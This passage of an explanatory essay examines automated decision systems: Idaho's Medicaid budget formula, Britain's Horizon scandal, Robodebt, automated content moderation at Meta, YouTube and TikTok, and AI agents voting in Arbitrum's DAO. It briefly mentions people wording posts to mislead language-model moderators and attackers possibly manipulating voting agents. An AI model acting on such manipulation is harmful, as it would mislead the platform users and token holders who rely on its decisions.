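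The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how the software worked. An assessor recorded the person's needs on a form. The software started from a fixed amount and added or subtracted money for each answer. One woman's calculation began at $24,476.75. The software took off $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments. The starting amount had once been $54,965, according to Courthouse News.

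The state's notices listed factors that might have affected a person's budget, but did not identify which ones had reduced it. Judge Lynn Winmill ruled this inadequate in a 2014 decision quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014). Without the reasons, people could not tell whether the assessor had made a mistake, the formula was wrong or the state had simply decided to spend less.

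There was good reason to doubt the formula. The state started with 3,512 people's records, but so many were faulty or incomplete that its statistical software could use only 733. Its own staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of people too little. The state also abolished a review that had been catching many errors. In earlier years, when staff could reconsider a budget, they raised 62% of those they reviewed. People with a strong case were probably more likely to ask for a review, so this doesn't mean that most budgets were wrong.

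People could still appeal, but they had little chance of proving a mistake. Much of an assessment rested on scores in a booklet of about 20 pages, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state did not allow the booklet at hearings because the publisher wanted to protect its copyright and stop people from preparing their answers. Hearing officers could send a case back for another look, but could not change the budget themselves. Few participants could have managed an appeal alone, and the state did not pay anyone specifically to help them. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure that people without family or a willing volunteer could appeal, a programme manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

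In 2014 Winmill let the case proceed on behalf of everyone in the programme and stopped the cuts for all of them, restoring about $16 million of support, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance* (2014). In 2016 he ruled that the formula was unreliable enough to violate the participants' constitutional rights, and the state agreed to replace it.

The state then chose a new assessment whose publisher also insisted on keeping its manual secret. In 2023 another federal judge, Dale, ruled that participants must be able to see the manual in some cases, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). The publisher then stopped working with Idaho. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), Winmill held the state in contempt for failing to install a new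 system by June 2022. He did not blame the state for choosing that assessment, because the participants' own lawyers had been in the group that compared the options, and apparently nobody had thought to ask about the manual. By January 2026 the department was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

Even so, the lawsuit has protected people. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains that until a new system is ready, each participant's budget stays at the highest level that person has had since July 2011. The order covered everyone and gave them most of what they needed long before the state could design a fair formula.

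Australia has a more recent dispute over home care for older people. Under Support at Home, a programme that began in November 2025, an assessor visits the person and enters their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of ongoing funding, from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. When the programme began, assessors reportedly could not override the result, even if they thought it was plainly too low. Like the nurses in Arkansas, they could not add anything for needs the formula left out. People can ask for a review, but whether that helps depends on whether the reviewer can choose a different level or only correct the answers and rerun the algorithm.

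### Who has to prove that the computer was wrong?

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 local postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting. The evidence came from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, which sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. In 2015, a screen froze while someone was recording an £8,000 cash transfer. They pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000.

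Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. According to Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted this requirement removed because a prosecution could fail on a technicality. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing it, and the change took effect in 2000. Courts now presume that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

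This presumption saves time, because most computers work most of the time and a court can't examine every cash till and speed camera. But it meant the postmasters needed evidence of a fault, and the records of Horizon's faults belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. The Post Office also told many of them that nobody else had reported such problems, so they didn't know that other people's experience would support their own.

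Restoring the old requirement might not have saved the accused, since the Post Office could have found a witness to testify that Horizon was working. Seeing Horizon's error records would have helped them more. Experts whom the Ministry of Justice consulted made a similar point in IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), which treats disclosure as central to a fair trial.

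About 550 postmasters eventually sued together, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. Courts began to overturn convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that cancelled hundreds more without requiring each person to appeal.

Changing the presumption has taken longer. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summed it up as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise, and asked for views on reform. The need for reform extends beyond the Post Office: Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes the cover-up of a bug in the courts service's own software that had made evidence disappear or appear to be missing. The presumption was still in place in March 2026, when Lord Beamish called it an absurdity in Parallel Parliament's record of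 the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). He wanted the government to deal with civil cases as well as criminal ones. Lord Stockwood, a minister, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

### Why winning one case did not stop a scheme

An agency can lose every appeal and still profit from a bad rule. Suppose it wrongly bills 1,000 people for debts of A$2,000 each. If 50 appeal and all 50 win, the agency gives up A$100,000 and can still collect A$1.9 million from the others. It has no financial reason to change the rule unless many more people appeal or somebody forces it to reopen the cases of those who didn't.

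Under Robodebt, tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based only on averaged income, but decisions at their level were unpublished and bound the department only in the case being decided. The department could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions, but it accepted the losses and kept averaging. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero before a judge could rule on the method.

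Tribunal members sometimes disagree, so a department cannot rewrite its rules every time one of them finds against it, but it can appeal a decision it thinks is wrong and get a ruling that settles the question. The government did not appeal, and it kept using its method without knowing whether it was legal.

The people who won relief for everyone did so by making the dispute about more than one person. In Idaho they did this through a class action, and in the Netherlands through a new ruling from the highest court. The postmasters' joint lawsuit exposed Horizon's faults, but many of those convicted still needed an Act of Parliament to clear their names. Social media users can face a similar problem when a platform restores one post but leaves the faulty rule in place.

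### Would Citron's proposals have helped?

The legal scholar Danielle Citron warned of many of these problems in *Technological Due Process* (2008). US agencies are supposed to invite public comment before they make a general rule, and to give people notice and a hearing when they decide individual cases. Citron argued that automation weakens both protections. Programmers can change a rule without public comment when they translate it into code, and the software then applies their version to people who can't find out what it is. In Colorado, programmers had put hundreds of incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, some of which denied people medical care or food assistance.

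Citron wanted each system to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind every decision, so that agencies could give people real reasons. Hearing officers would learn about people's tendency to trust computers too much, and would have to explain how far they had relied on a computer's output. Agencies would publish their code and test it, and would not automate decisions that call for discretion. Citron also argued that a court deciding whether it costs too much to examine software for one claimant should count the benefit to everyone else the same error would affect.

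The Idaho case is the best evidence for these proposals. Better explanations of decisions and access to the scoring booklet would have let people find mistakes in their own assessments, and regular testing would have shown how often the formula gave people too little. The Post Office case supports the proposal on access to evidence, but also shows that keeping records is not enough. Fujitsu had records of Horizon's errors, but the people on trial needed a right to see them.

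Her proposals would have helped the Dutch parents less. An audit trail could have shown why the model selected a family, and publishing the model would have exposed its use of nationality. But the all-or-nothing rule was already known, and judges upheld it because they believed the law required it, not because they were deferring to a computer. Parents needed judges who would ask whether taking back a whole year's benefit was a fair response to a small mistake.

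Publishing and testing Robodebt's method might have stopped the scheme early, but better hearings alone would not have. Some tribunal members had already understood the error and ruled against it, but the department could cancel the debt of the person who appealed and keep sending letters to everyone else.

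## How does automated content moderation fail?

Correcting one formula would have prevented most of Robodebt's false debts. Content moderation is harder to fix because much of it depends on software that estimates whether a post breaks the rules. Good estimates are sometimes wrong, so a platform with billions of posts makes many mistakes even when its software works as intended.

### From a post to a ban

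The platform's software recognises files the company has already banned, such as known images of child abuse, by calculating a short code called a hash from each upload and comparing it with the hashes of the banned files. Nobody has to view the picture again. Matching works well for copies but can't recognise a new image. It also doesn't account for why someone posted a file, so a journalist's clip from a terrorist video may match as easily as a supporter's.

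New material goes to a classifier, a statistical model that scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule. The company might remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer and leave the rest alone. Lowering these thresholds catches more forbidden posts, but also more harmless ones.

A removal can also count against the user's account. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes the penalties at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and set up the board to review its decisions. A first "strike" usually brings only a warning. Strikes expire after a year, but Meta disables an account that collects too many. It can also disable an account immediately for a violation as serious as posting child abuse images. Facebook suspends repeat offenders for increasingly long periods. Instagram doesn't, and mainly stops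 them from broadcasting live, which accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer can't do anyway. Meta has published conflicting thresholds for a 30-day restriction, with five strikes on one page and ten on another.

Users can appeal, but the second look may also come from software.

### Why an accurate classifier removes so many harmless posts

Suppose people publish 10 million posts and 1% of them, or 100,000, break the rules. A classifier removes 95% of these posts and 1% of the rest, so it makes 95,000 correct removals and 99,000 wrong ones. It classifies about 99% of all posts correctly, yet more than half of its removals are mistakes, because there are 99 harmless posts for every one that breaks the rules.

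The company could raise the threshold. If the classifier then caught 80% of the forbidden posts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would remove 80,000 posts correctly and 9,900 wrongly. Only one removal in nine would be a mistake, but 20,000 forbidden posts would stay up instead of 5,000.

The problem gets worse as the offence gets rarer. If only 0.1% of posts broke the rules, the original classifier would remove more than ten harmless posts for each forbidden one. A classifier for a rare offence such as child exploitation must therefore have an extremely low false-positive rate, or most of the people it flags will be innocent.

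Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025 resemble the example with the higher threshold. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta also says it wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts, which sounds much better because it divides the same mistakes by hundreds of billions of posts. According to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, there were more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or over half a million a day in total. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

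### What happened when YouTube's reviewers went home

YouTube's software normally flags videos for human reviewers, who find every quarter that millions of them break no rules. In spring 2020, the pandemic kept many reviewers at home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* explains that the company could either remove only what its remaining reviewers could check, and miss more harmful videos, or let the software remove videos without a check. It chose the software, knowing that more harmless videos would be taken down.

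Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the number of removals before and after the change, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* the number of appeals:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
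| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |

Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. This suggests that a larger share of the removals were wrong. Relying more on machines than people may not explain the whole increase, though, because YouTube also chose to accept lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. It also assigned extra resources to appeals, which may have helped it find more of its mistakes.

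YouTube limited the damage by not giving strikes for videos that only software had reviewed, unless it was very confident that a video broke the rules. Uploaders could still lose a harmless video, but they were unlikely to lose their channel over it.

### Why platforms automate anyway

No workforce could read the hundreds of billions of posts that appear on Facebook and Instagram every quarter. Software can also act before a post does much harm. Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Automation also spares moderators some of the work of watching killings and child abuse all day, which can cause post-traumatic stress disorder.

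Missed posts can be dangerous too. In the case the Oversight Board reviewed, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Better automatic detection could have protected her sooner, and would have helped people who know nobody at Meta even more.

The scale of a platform is a stronger reason to automate finding posts than to automate deciding what to do with them. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, and had 3,738 moderators for the region (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). To check every removal, each moderator would have had to review more than 200 per working day, on top of handling reports and appeals. That would require more staff,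 but far less work than reading everything people post. TikTok says that 97.6% of its automated decisions in an earlier period proved correct, as Social Media Today reported. At that rate, its software would have wrongly removed more than two million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026.

### False claims and false reports

People can also use moderation systems against each other. YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with reference files from owners of music and video. When an upload matches a file, the file's owner can block the upload or take its advertising income. Google's *Learn about Content ID claims* describes taking the income as the most common choice for music. Someone who falsely claims to own a recording can therefore earn money from other people's videos.

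The uploader can dispute a claim, but the claimant reviews the dispute first. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that claimants have 30 days to drop the claim, uphold it or demand the video's removal. If they do nothing, the claim expires.

In 2025 YouTube uploaders disputed 12,840,608 Content ID claims, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67.42% of those disputes, according to a TorrentFreak article copied on chat.macaw.me. Those who lost and appealed won 75% of the time. A win doesn't always mean the claim was false. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* notes that uploaders typically win because the claimant gives up or misses the deadline, and a large music company may not think a small video is worth arguing over.

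Some of the 99.49% of claims that uploaders didn't dispute may also have been wrong. An uploader may let a false claim stand if it costs only a few dollars in ad revenue, especially since disputing it could provoke a demand to remove the video. When YouTube published similar figures for 2021, the digital rights group EFF objected that unhappy users can't protest by leaving, because YouTube has no real rival.

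Restricting who can make copyright claims seems to reduce abuse. Google's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2023 found attempted abuse ten times as common through YouTube's public form as through tools open only to selected copyright owners. In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through the form, almost 20 times the rate for Content ID claims.

Another tactic is coordinated reporting, in which members of a group all report the same account, hoping that the number of reports will trigger an automatic penalty or persuade a hurried reviewer. They risk very little. EU law requires platforms to stop processing reports and appeals from people who keep filing plainly baseless ones. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found that in the second half of 2025 the largest platforms imposed this penalty only 438 times for baseless reports, compared with 1,654,304 times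 for baseless appeals, nearly all of them at YouTube. The figure for reports covers only reports of illegal content, and platforms may punish false reporting in other ways.

### The Meta account bans

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, often for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes the case of a former London teacher it calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May under those rules. He spent a month appealing, and in June a human moderator apparently confirmed the ban. At the end of July Instagram restored his account and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Instagram banned him again, and so did Facebook.

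Meta admitted a problem with wrongly banned Facebook Groups but denied that the problem was wider. Outsiders can't tell how many of the bans were mistakes, and some of the people who complained had presumably broken the rules. But Meta frequently reversed bans when the BBC asked about them. It may sometimes have done so to avoid bad publicity, but the reversals suggest that its ordinary appeals process was missing mistakes that a closer look would have found.

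According to *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (Schneider, 2025), Meta also changed its rules in July 2025 so that it could disable an account for liking or saving child abuse material. The change made it easier to lose an account without posting anything, but it can't explain the bans that began that spring.

Banned users had few options. They could appeal in the app, but many suspected that software also decided the appeals. They could pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes customer support, but many who did were still frustrated. The Oversight Board's charter does not let it hear appeals from people who have lost their accounts. When the Board asked for comments on its first account case, it received more than 750 that met its terms, many from people who said Meta had never explained the ban or let them appeal. Some had opened a new account just to buy Meta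 Verified, but Meta disabled it too because banned users may not open another.

The bans continued into 2026. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only when the New York Times intervened.

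In March 2026 Meta promised that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Jasmine Ault of Toronto appealed in September. Within minutes she learned that her case was closed and she could not appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). Meta never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. If a person made that decision, they could hardly have reviewed the account's 20 years of posts in that time.

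Powerful users can get help much faster than other users. In October 2026, Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was restricting his accounts. Five days later, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or be fined about $98,000 a day (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). Meta blamed technical errors and promised that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

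The Oversight Board upheld the ban in its first case about an account ban because of threats to a journalist, and it used the decision to set out principles for fair appeals. In December it took up a second case, about an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name, according to the Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

### How often do European appeals succeed?

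The EU's Digital Services Act gives users more rights than most people elsewhere have. A platform must give reasons for removing a post or suspending an account, and must let the user complain. If the complaint fails, the user can go to an independent dispute body, but its decision does not bind the platform. Platforms also send their reasons to a public database, which records how they reached each decision but can't show whether it was right. By early 2026, platforms were making about half of their moderation decisions without human control, according to heise online's *50 million times right*.

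Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through internal complaints, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). For the second half of 2025, Maynard found a reversal rate of 39.1% among the largest platforms that disclosed results. Rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, with TikTok at 46.2%.

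Very few users go further than an internal complaint. They took 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in those six months, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, but often because they had not taken part. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the platform had not handed over the disputed material, so the centre decided for the user by default. The centre could review the material in nearly 3,000 disputes, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. That figure includes complaints that a platform had left a harmful post up. Where the platform had removed a post, the centre disagreed in 52% of cases.

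Reviewers can overturn half of all appeals even when far fewer than half of removals are wrong, because users whose posts were removed by mistake may be more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 10% of them by mistake. If 10% of the wrongly treated users appeal but only 1% of the others do, the reviewers receive 10,000 valid appeals and 9,000 invalid ones. If they decide every appeal correctly, they will overturn 53% of them, and 90,000 mistakes will remain because nobody appealed.

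Measuring the overall error rate would require independent reviewers to check a random sample of all decisions, including decisions to leave posts up. Meta's figure of 90% correct removals is closer to this than any overturn rate, because it covers posts whose owners never complained, but Meta was assessing its own work.

The dispute bodies have done least for people who have lost their accounts. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but it could review fewer than 150 because platforms didn't send what it needed for the others. It overturned about a third of those it reviewed, but the platforms chose what to send, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Most of the other users waited for a default decision, which a platform could ignore. The centre can't consider cases about hacked accounts or child abuse material, so it could not have helped Ryan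 even if he had lived in the EU. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions breaks the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

### Language models as moderators

Older classifiers often struggle with satire and new slang. A language model can use context to interpret a post, though people can word posts to mislead it. In May 2025 Meta reported that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, according to WYSU (2025). Meta was already using them to clear posts that almost certainly broke no rule, so that reviewers could concentrate on harder ones.

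Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports early results. One system found more than twice as many forbidden sexual solicitations as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no existing team had caught. The new models cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta's earlier systems handled about 80 languages.

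By June 2026, language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company wanted to reach at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace reports that Meta found the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Meta has said that its older tools, rather than the language models, banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about. The mistaken bans of 2025 are therefore weak evidence against language models, and replacing the older tools might prevent some similar mistakes.

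An average improvement of 13% is modest, however, and doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes in total. If the models made 15% more decisions than the people they replaced, the number of errors would be about the same. Several employees told the Guardian that the models handle nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). Their account and Meta's averages could both be accurate, because the averages could hide worse results for some languages or rules.

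Meta is meanwhile reducing the staff who could catch the models' mistakes. It cut its moderators for the EU from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900, according to Drecksler (2026). One employee told the Guardian that, several times recently, they had taken a problem to a moderation team and found that the whole team was gone.

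## What has happened where AI agents were given institutional roles?

Meta uses language models to judge posts under rules that it writes and can change at will. A few organisations have gone further and given AI agents votes, a budget or a government title. The best-documented case is Arbitrum, whose DAO lent 7 million votes to a project for small token holders. About five months later, the project's team announced that AI agents would cast those votes.

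### Seven million votes for small holders

*Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024), a proposal by a team called Event Horizon, aimed to raise the low turnout among small holders of Arbitrum's token, ARB. It asked Arbitrum's DAO to lend 7 million ARB from its treasury for a year to a pool that anyone could help direct. Participants needed only a free pass and an identity check meant to stop people from signing up twice. The pool would cast all 7 million votes for whichever option most participants chose. If ten people took part, each would in effect direct 700,000 ARB, so low turnout was supposed to attract newcomers.

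The DAO agreed, and added 325,000 ARB to pay the team and a five-member oversight committee, including one member from Event Horizon. The pool could vote with the borrowed tokens but not spend them. Any three committee members could block one of the pool's votes, but only by making it abstain. The DAO could recall the tokens through a simple poll.

Before the final vote, the DAO had asked the security firm OpenZeppelin to examine the plan. The firm's *Event Horizon Proposal Review* found that outsiders could not inspect the software that counted the pool's votes, and warned that the committee would have only 24 hours to spot and block a bad vote. OpenZeppelin thought the worst risk, unless somebody broke into Event Horizon's accounts, was that the team would break its promises about how it would use the votes.

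Few newcomers came. Event Horizon had hoped for more than 2,600 voters but reported an average of about 15 per proposal in October and 18 in December (Event Horizon, 2024). Some of these were delegates who already had votes of their own. In the December update, the team mentioned a new idea, letting each user create an AI agent to vote for them.

### The switch to AI voters

Event Horizon launched the agents in early 2025. Each user spent about two minutes answering questions about what they wanted from the DAO. Each user's agent then read every new proposal, and later the forum discussion too, and voted without being asked. Users could see how their agent intended to vote and tell it to vote differently. Each agent had one vote inside the pool, and the majority still decided how all 7 million ARB would be cast. According to Event Horizon, the number of voters rose from about 10 to 150 in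 two weeks.

The team also made the change for security reasons. Somebody had recently used several identities to influence the pool, apparently as a prank, and Event Horizon suspected a delegate. Routing every vote through an agent let the team read users' conversations with their agents, track their internet addresses and freeze any group of agents that looked suspicious. A user whose agent was frozen by mistake could appeal on the DAO's public forum, but would have to reveal which account was theirs.

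Event Horizon admitted that this centralised control, but argued that users had paid nothing for their votes and weren't entitled to them. That is a reasonable way to protect a free service from abuse, but an odd position for a project meant to give small holders a voice, since a company could now silence them. The team also extended the time for blocking a vote to 22 hours, still less than the 24 hours that had worried OpenZeppelin. The Multisig Support Service (MSS), which looked after the DAO's shared wallets, now had the power to block votes.

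Supporters of AI voters argued that a vote matters because it expresses what someone wants, regardless of who casts it. Event Horizon asked whether the DAO would rather have 10 people voting by hand or 10,000 agents that matched their owners' wishes 90% of the time. This argument is stronger than some critics allowed, because a person who never votes has no influence, and an agent that usually matches their wishes could represent them better.

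When agents vote on people's behalf, the direction of their mistakes matters as well as the number. Suppose 1,000 people have agents that vote as they would 95% of the time, and 520 of them favour a proposal. If supporters' and opponents' agents are equally likely to err, about 518 agents vote yes and the proposal passes. But agents that run on the same language model may all misread a proposal in the same way. If all 50 mistakes turn a yes into a no, only 470 agents vote yes and the proposal fails.

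Event Horizon gave its percentages only as illustrations. It planned to ask users after votes whether they agreed with their agents, and to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. But users who had forgotten about their agents would also count as continuing to use them, and the agents were designed for people who did not want to spend time on governance.

### The dispute over the mandate

Event Horizon maintained that its mission had not changed. It had promised to increase the number of voters, and people could still vote as they wished by instructing their agents. A delegate replied in *Event Horizon Updates* that the change was "simply unacceptable" without a new vote. In the delegate's view, the DAO had lent its tokens to involve people who had something to say, not disinterested users with agents.

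The 2024 proposal gives some support to both sides. It promised more voters, but it also promised that they would bring new ideas and take part in discussion. An agent that votes automatically raises the number of voters without necessarily doing either. A delegate drifts from its mandate when it keeps pursuing the easily counted part of a task and neglects the task's purpose. Here Event Horizon's human team caused the drift, since the agents only did what the team had built them to do.

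In May 2025 L2BEAT, which had supported the original loan, asked the DAO to settle the matter. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* offered three choices:

- **A:** accept the switch to agents and leave the pool with 7 million ARB.
- **B:** accept the switch but cut the pool to 100,000 ARB.
- **C:** end the project and take back everything.

The strongest argument for A was about Arbitrum's quorum and had little to do with AI. Arbitrum was struggling to reach quorum, and a block of 7 million tokens that always voted helped. The DAO was about to consider lowering the quorum for its most important decisions from 5% to 4.5%, and one delegate estimated that losing the pool would cancel about a quarter of the benefit of that change. The delegate later switched to B after deciding that the quorum was a separate problem. That was a good reason, because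 automatic votes can fill a quorum without showing that members support a decision. Other supporters of A thought 100,000 tokens was too few and wanted the pool to keep 500,000 or a million.

Those who chose C thought that even a small loan would reward Event Horizon for changing its plans without permission, and that other projects would then do the same. One complained that L2BEAT should not have been left to hold the team to account. Another opposed replacing people with AI in any DAO, because DAOs were meant to be a more human alternative to traditional institutions.

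Supporters of B wanted the experiment to continue, but with too few votes to decide anything important. Many were enthusiastic about AI agents and objected only to the lack of consent. In the discussion of L2BEAT's proposal, a group called SEEDGov noted that the pool had 187 active agents although only 18 people had voted in December, and asked who was controlling the agents. Another delegate conceded in the same thread that the DAO had never set clear targets for the project, which made it hard to say whether the project had failed.

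The pool also voted on its own future, with 189 votes for option B, which meant giving up almost all the agents' power, 25 for A and 3 for C. This may not have been restraint by the agents, because Event Horizon had already welcomed L2BEAT's proposal on the forum that its agents read, and outsiders could not tell how many users had told their agents what to do.

Option B won, and the MSS began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury. Voting ended on 5 June, according to GFX Labs (2025), a delegate that backed B. In a second poll that closed the same day, the DAO voted on whether to shut down the MSS, because a fall in ARB's price had reduced its budget. The DAO could therefore have lost the body that supervised the pool for a reason unrelated to the pool.

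### What became of the pool

A later article on such experiments, *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, reports that the loan expired around September 2025 and members chose not to renew it, and presents this as showing the value of a time limit. But the forum record shows that members had taken back almost all the votes three months earlier, so they were protected by their power to recall the tokens before the year was up. The article also credits the agents with handling $204 million worth of votes. Event Horizon had reported that total, which covered votes by people in several DAOs, in October 2024, before it had any agents.

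The agents kept voting for a while after the cut. The pool recorded 381 votes in Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Transfer 8,500 ETH from the Treasury to ATMC’s ETH Treasury Strategies* (2025), a poll that ended on 1 October 2025. It recorded two in a similar poll in March 2026, chvax.eth's *[ARBITRUM] Automate the Consolidation of Idle Funds into the Treasury Management Portfolio*. Event Horizon had said earlier that its agents would go on voting "in perpetuity". The fall suggests that most of them had stopped voting altogether, because users who lost interest would have left their agents running.

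Delegates complained far more about the lack of consent than about any particular vote the agents cast. In the discussion of *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, the team's plan for expanding the project, one participant did say that the pool's actions in a grants programme election had affected their own team. Event Horizon then stayed out of such elections. Others worried that nobody knew how attackers might manipulate the agents, or that Arbitrum would come to depend on a single supplier.

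The agents produced at least one useful idea. When the DAO was considering the lower quorum, about 93% of the agents were in favour. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* describes how the team then had one agent argue for each side. An ordinary vote count would have recorded only that 7% were against, but the agent representing the minority proposed making any further reduction harder to pass, so that lowering the quorum would not become a habit.

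### Plans for other AI delegates

The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, planned to introduce AI agents in stages. Its *AI Governance Product Roadmap* promised a dashboard to evaluate proposals by the end of 2025, an AI delegate that would vote based on those evaluations in early 2026, and a "manager agent" by the middle of that year. The manager agent would add and remove members of the committees that made decisions, but would not make those decisions itself. This role could be more powerful than making the decisions directly, since choosing who sits on a committee can determine what it decides. One of the developers had a prototype that approved or rejected requests to join a group.

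The foundation released an early test version of the dashboard. The roadmap's discussion doesn't show either of the other two products reaching the public. One commenter praised the dashboard but thought it was too early to trust an agent with many votes.

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin proposed personal AI agents, or "stewards", that would learn their owner's preferences and vote accordingly. An agent that was unsure about an important question would ask its owner. This would address one weakness of Event Horizon's design, in which users had to check on their agents to catch a mistake. The safeguard would work only if the agent could tell when it was unsure and its owner answered. Buterin had not built such a system.

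Few projects have gone beyond this stage. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data from 1 September 2026, classified 855 blockchain projects that involve AI. Of the 750 with usable descriptions, 91 mentioned governance, and 44 of those mentioned an agent in the same sentence. The researchers read those 44 and found that 23 meant only that the project's token carried votes, 11 were about rules for controlling agents, and 10 described agents that take part in governing. One of the 10 is a large general-purpose blockchain, and the other nine were worth a combined $50 million, out of $15.46 billion for all the projects. The projects wrote these descriptions themselves, so fewer than 10 may have working agents.

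Money is part of the explanation. The foundation behind the Optimism blockchain had chosen x23.ai for its programme to develop AI delegates. The company closed in September 2025, saying it wanted to find a healthier business. DAOs are reluctant to pay for tools that everyone can use, and they may have to vote on each contract. Members who rely on such a company's agent to represent them could lose it if the company runs out of money.

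### Do AI voters decide as people do?

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Arbitrum. The system collected each proposal's text and forum discussion, the history of earlier votes and token price data. A language model then picked the option it judged best for the organisation's long-term growth and explained why. The researchers calculated the share of voting power on each proposal that had gone to the AI's choice. They compared the average share with how often a typical voter's tokens had backed the winning option, and reported that the AI's choices were strongly aligned with people's decisions.

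This suggests that a language model can read DAO proposals and reach conventional conclusions about them, but it doesn't show that the model would vote well. The AI voter saw how the voting had developed, including which side was leading and by how much, and how prices moved in the three days before and after the vote. A person voting on the first day has neither kind of information. With it, a system could often name the winner without understanding the proposal.

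The task may have been easy, since most DAO proposals are routine and most pass. A program that always voted yes would also have matched a large share of the results. The comparison would be more informative if it covered only close votes or included that program's score.

Matching the result is also a doubtful goal. The largest holders decide the result of a token vote, so an agent that reproduces it adds nothing for the small holders Event Horizon set out to help. Majorities can also be badly wrong, as when Tornado Cash's members approved the proposal that let an attacker take over their DAO. An AI voter that approved it would have scored well on this measure. Event Horizon's users instead needed to know how often an agent votes the way its own user would have.

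### A shop, a minister and a list of contracts

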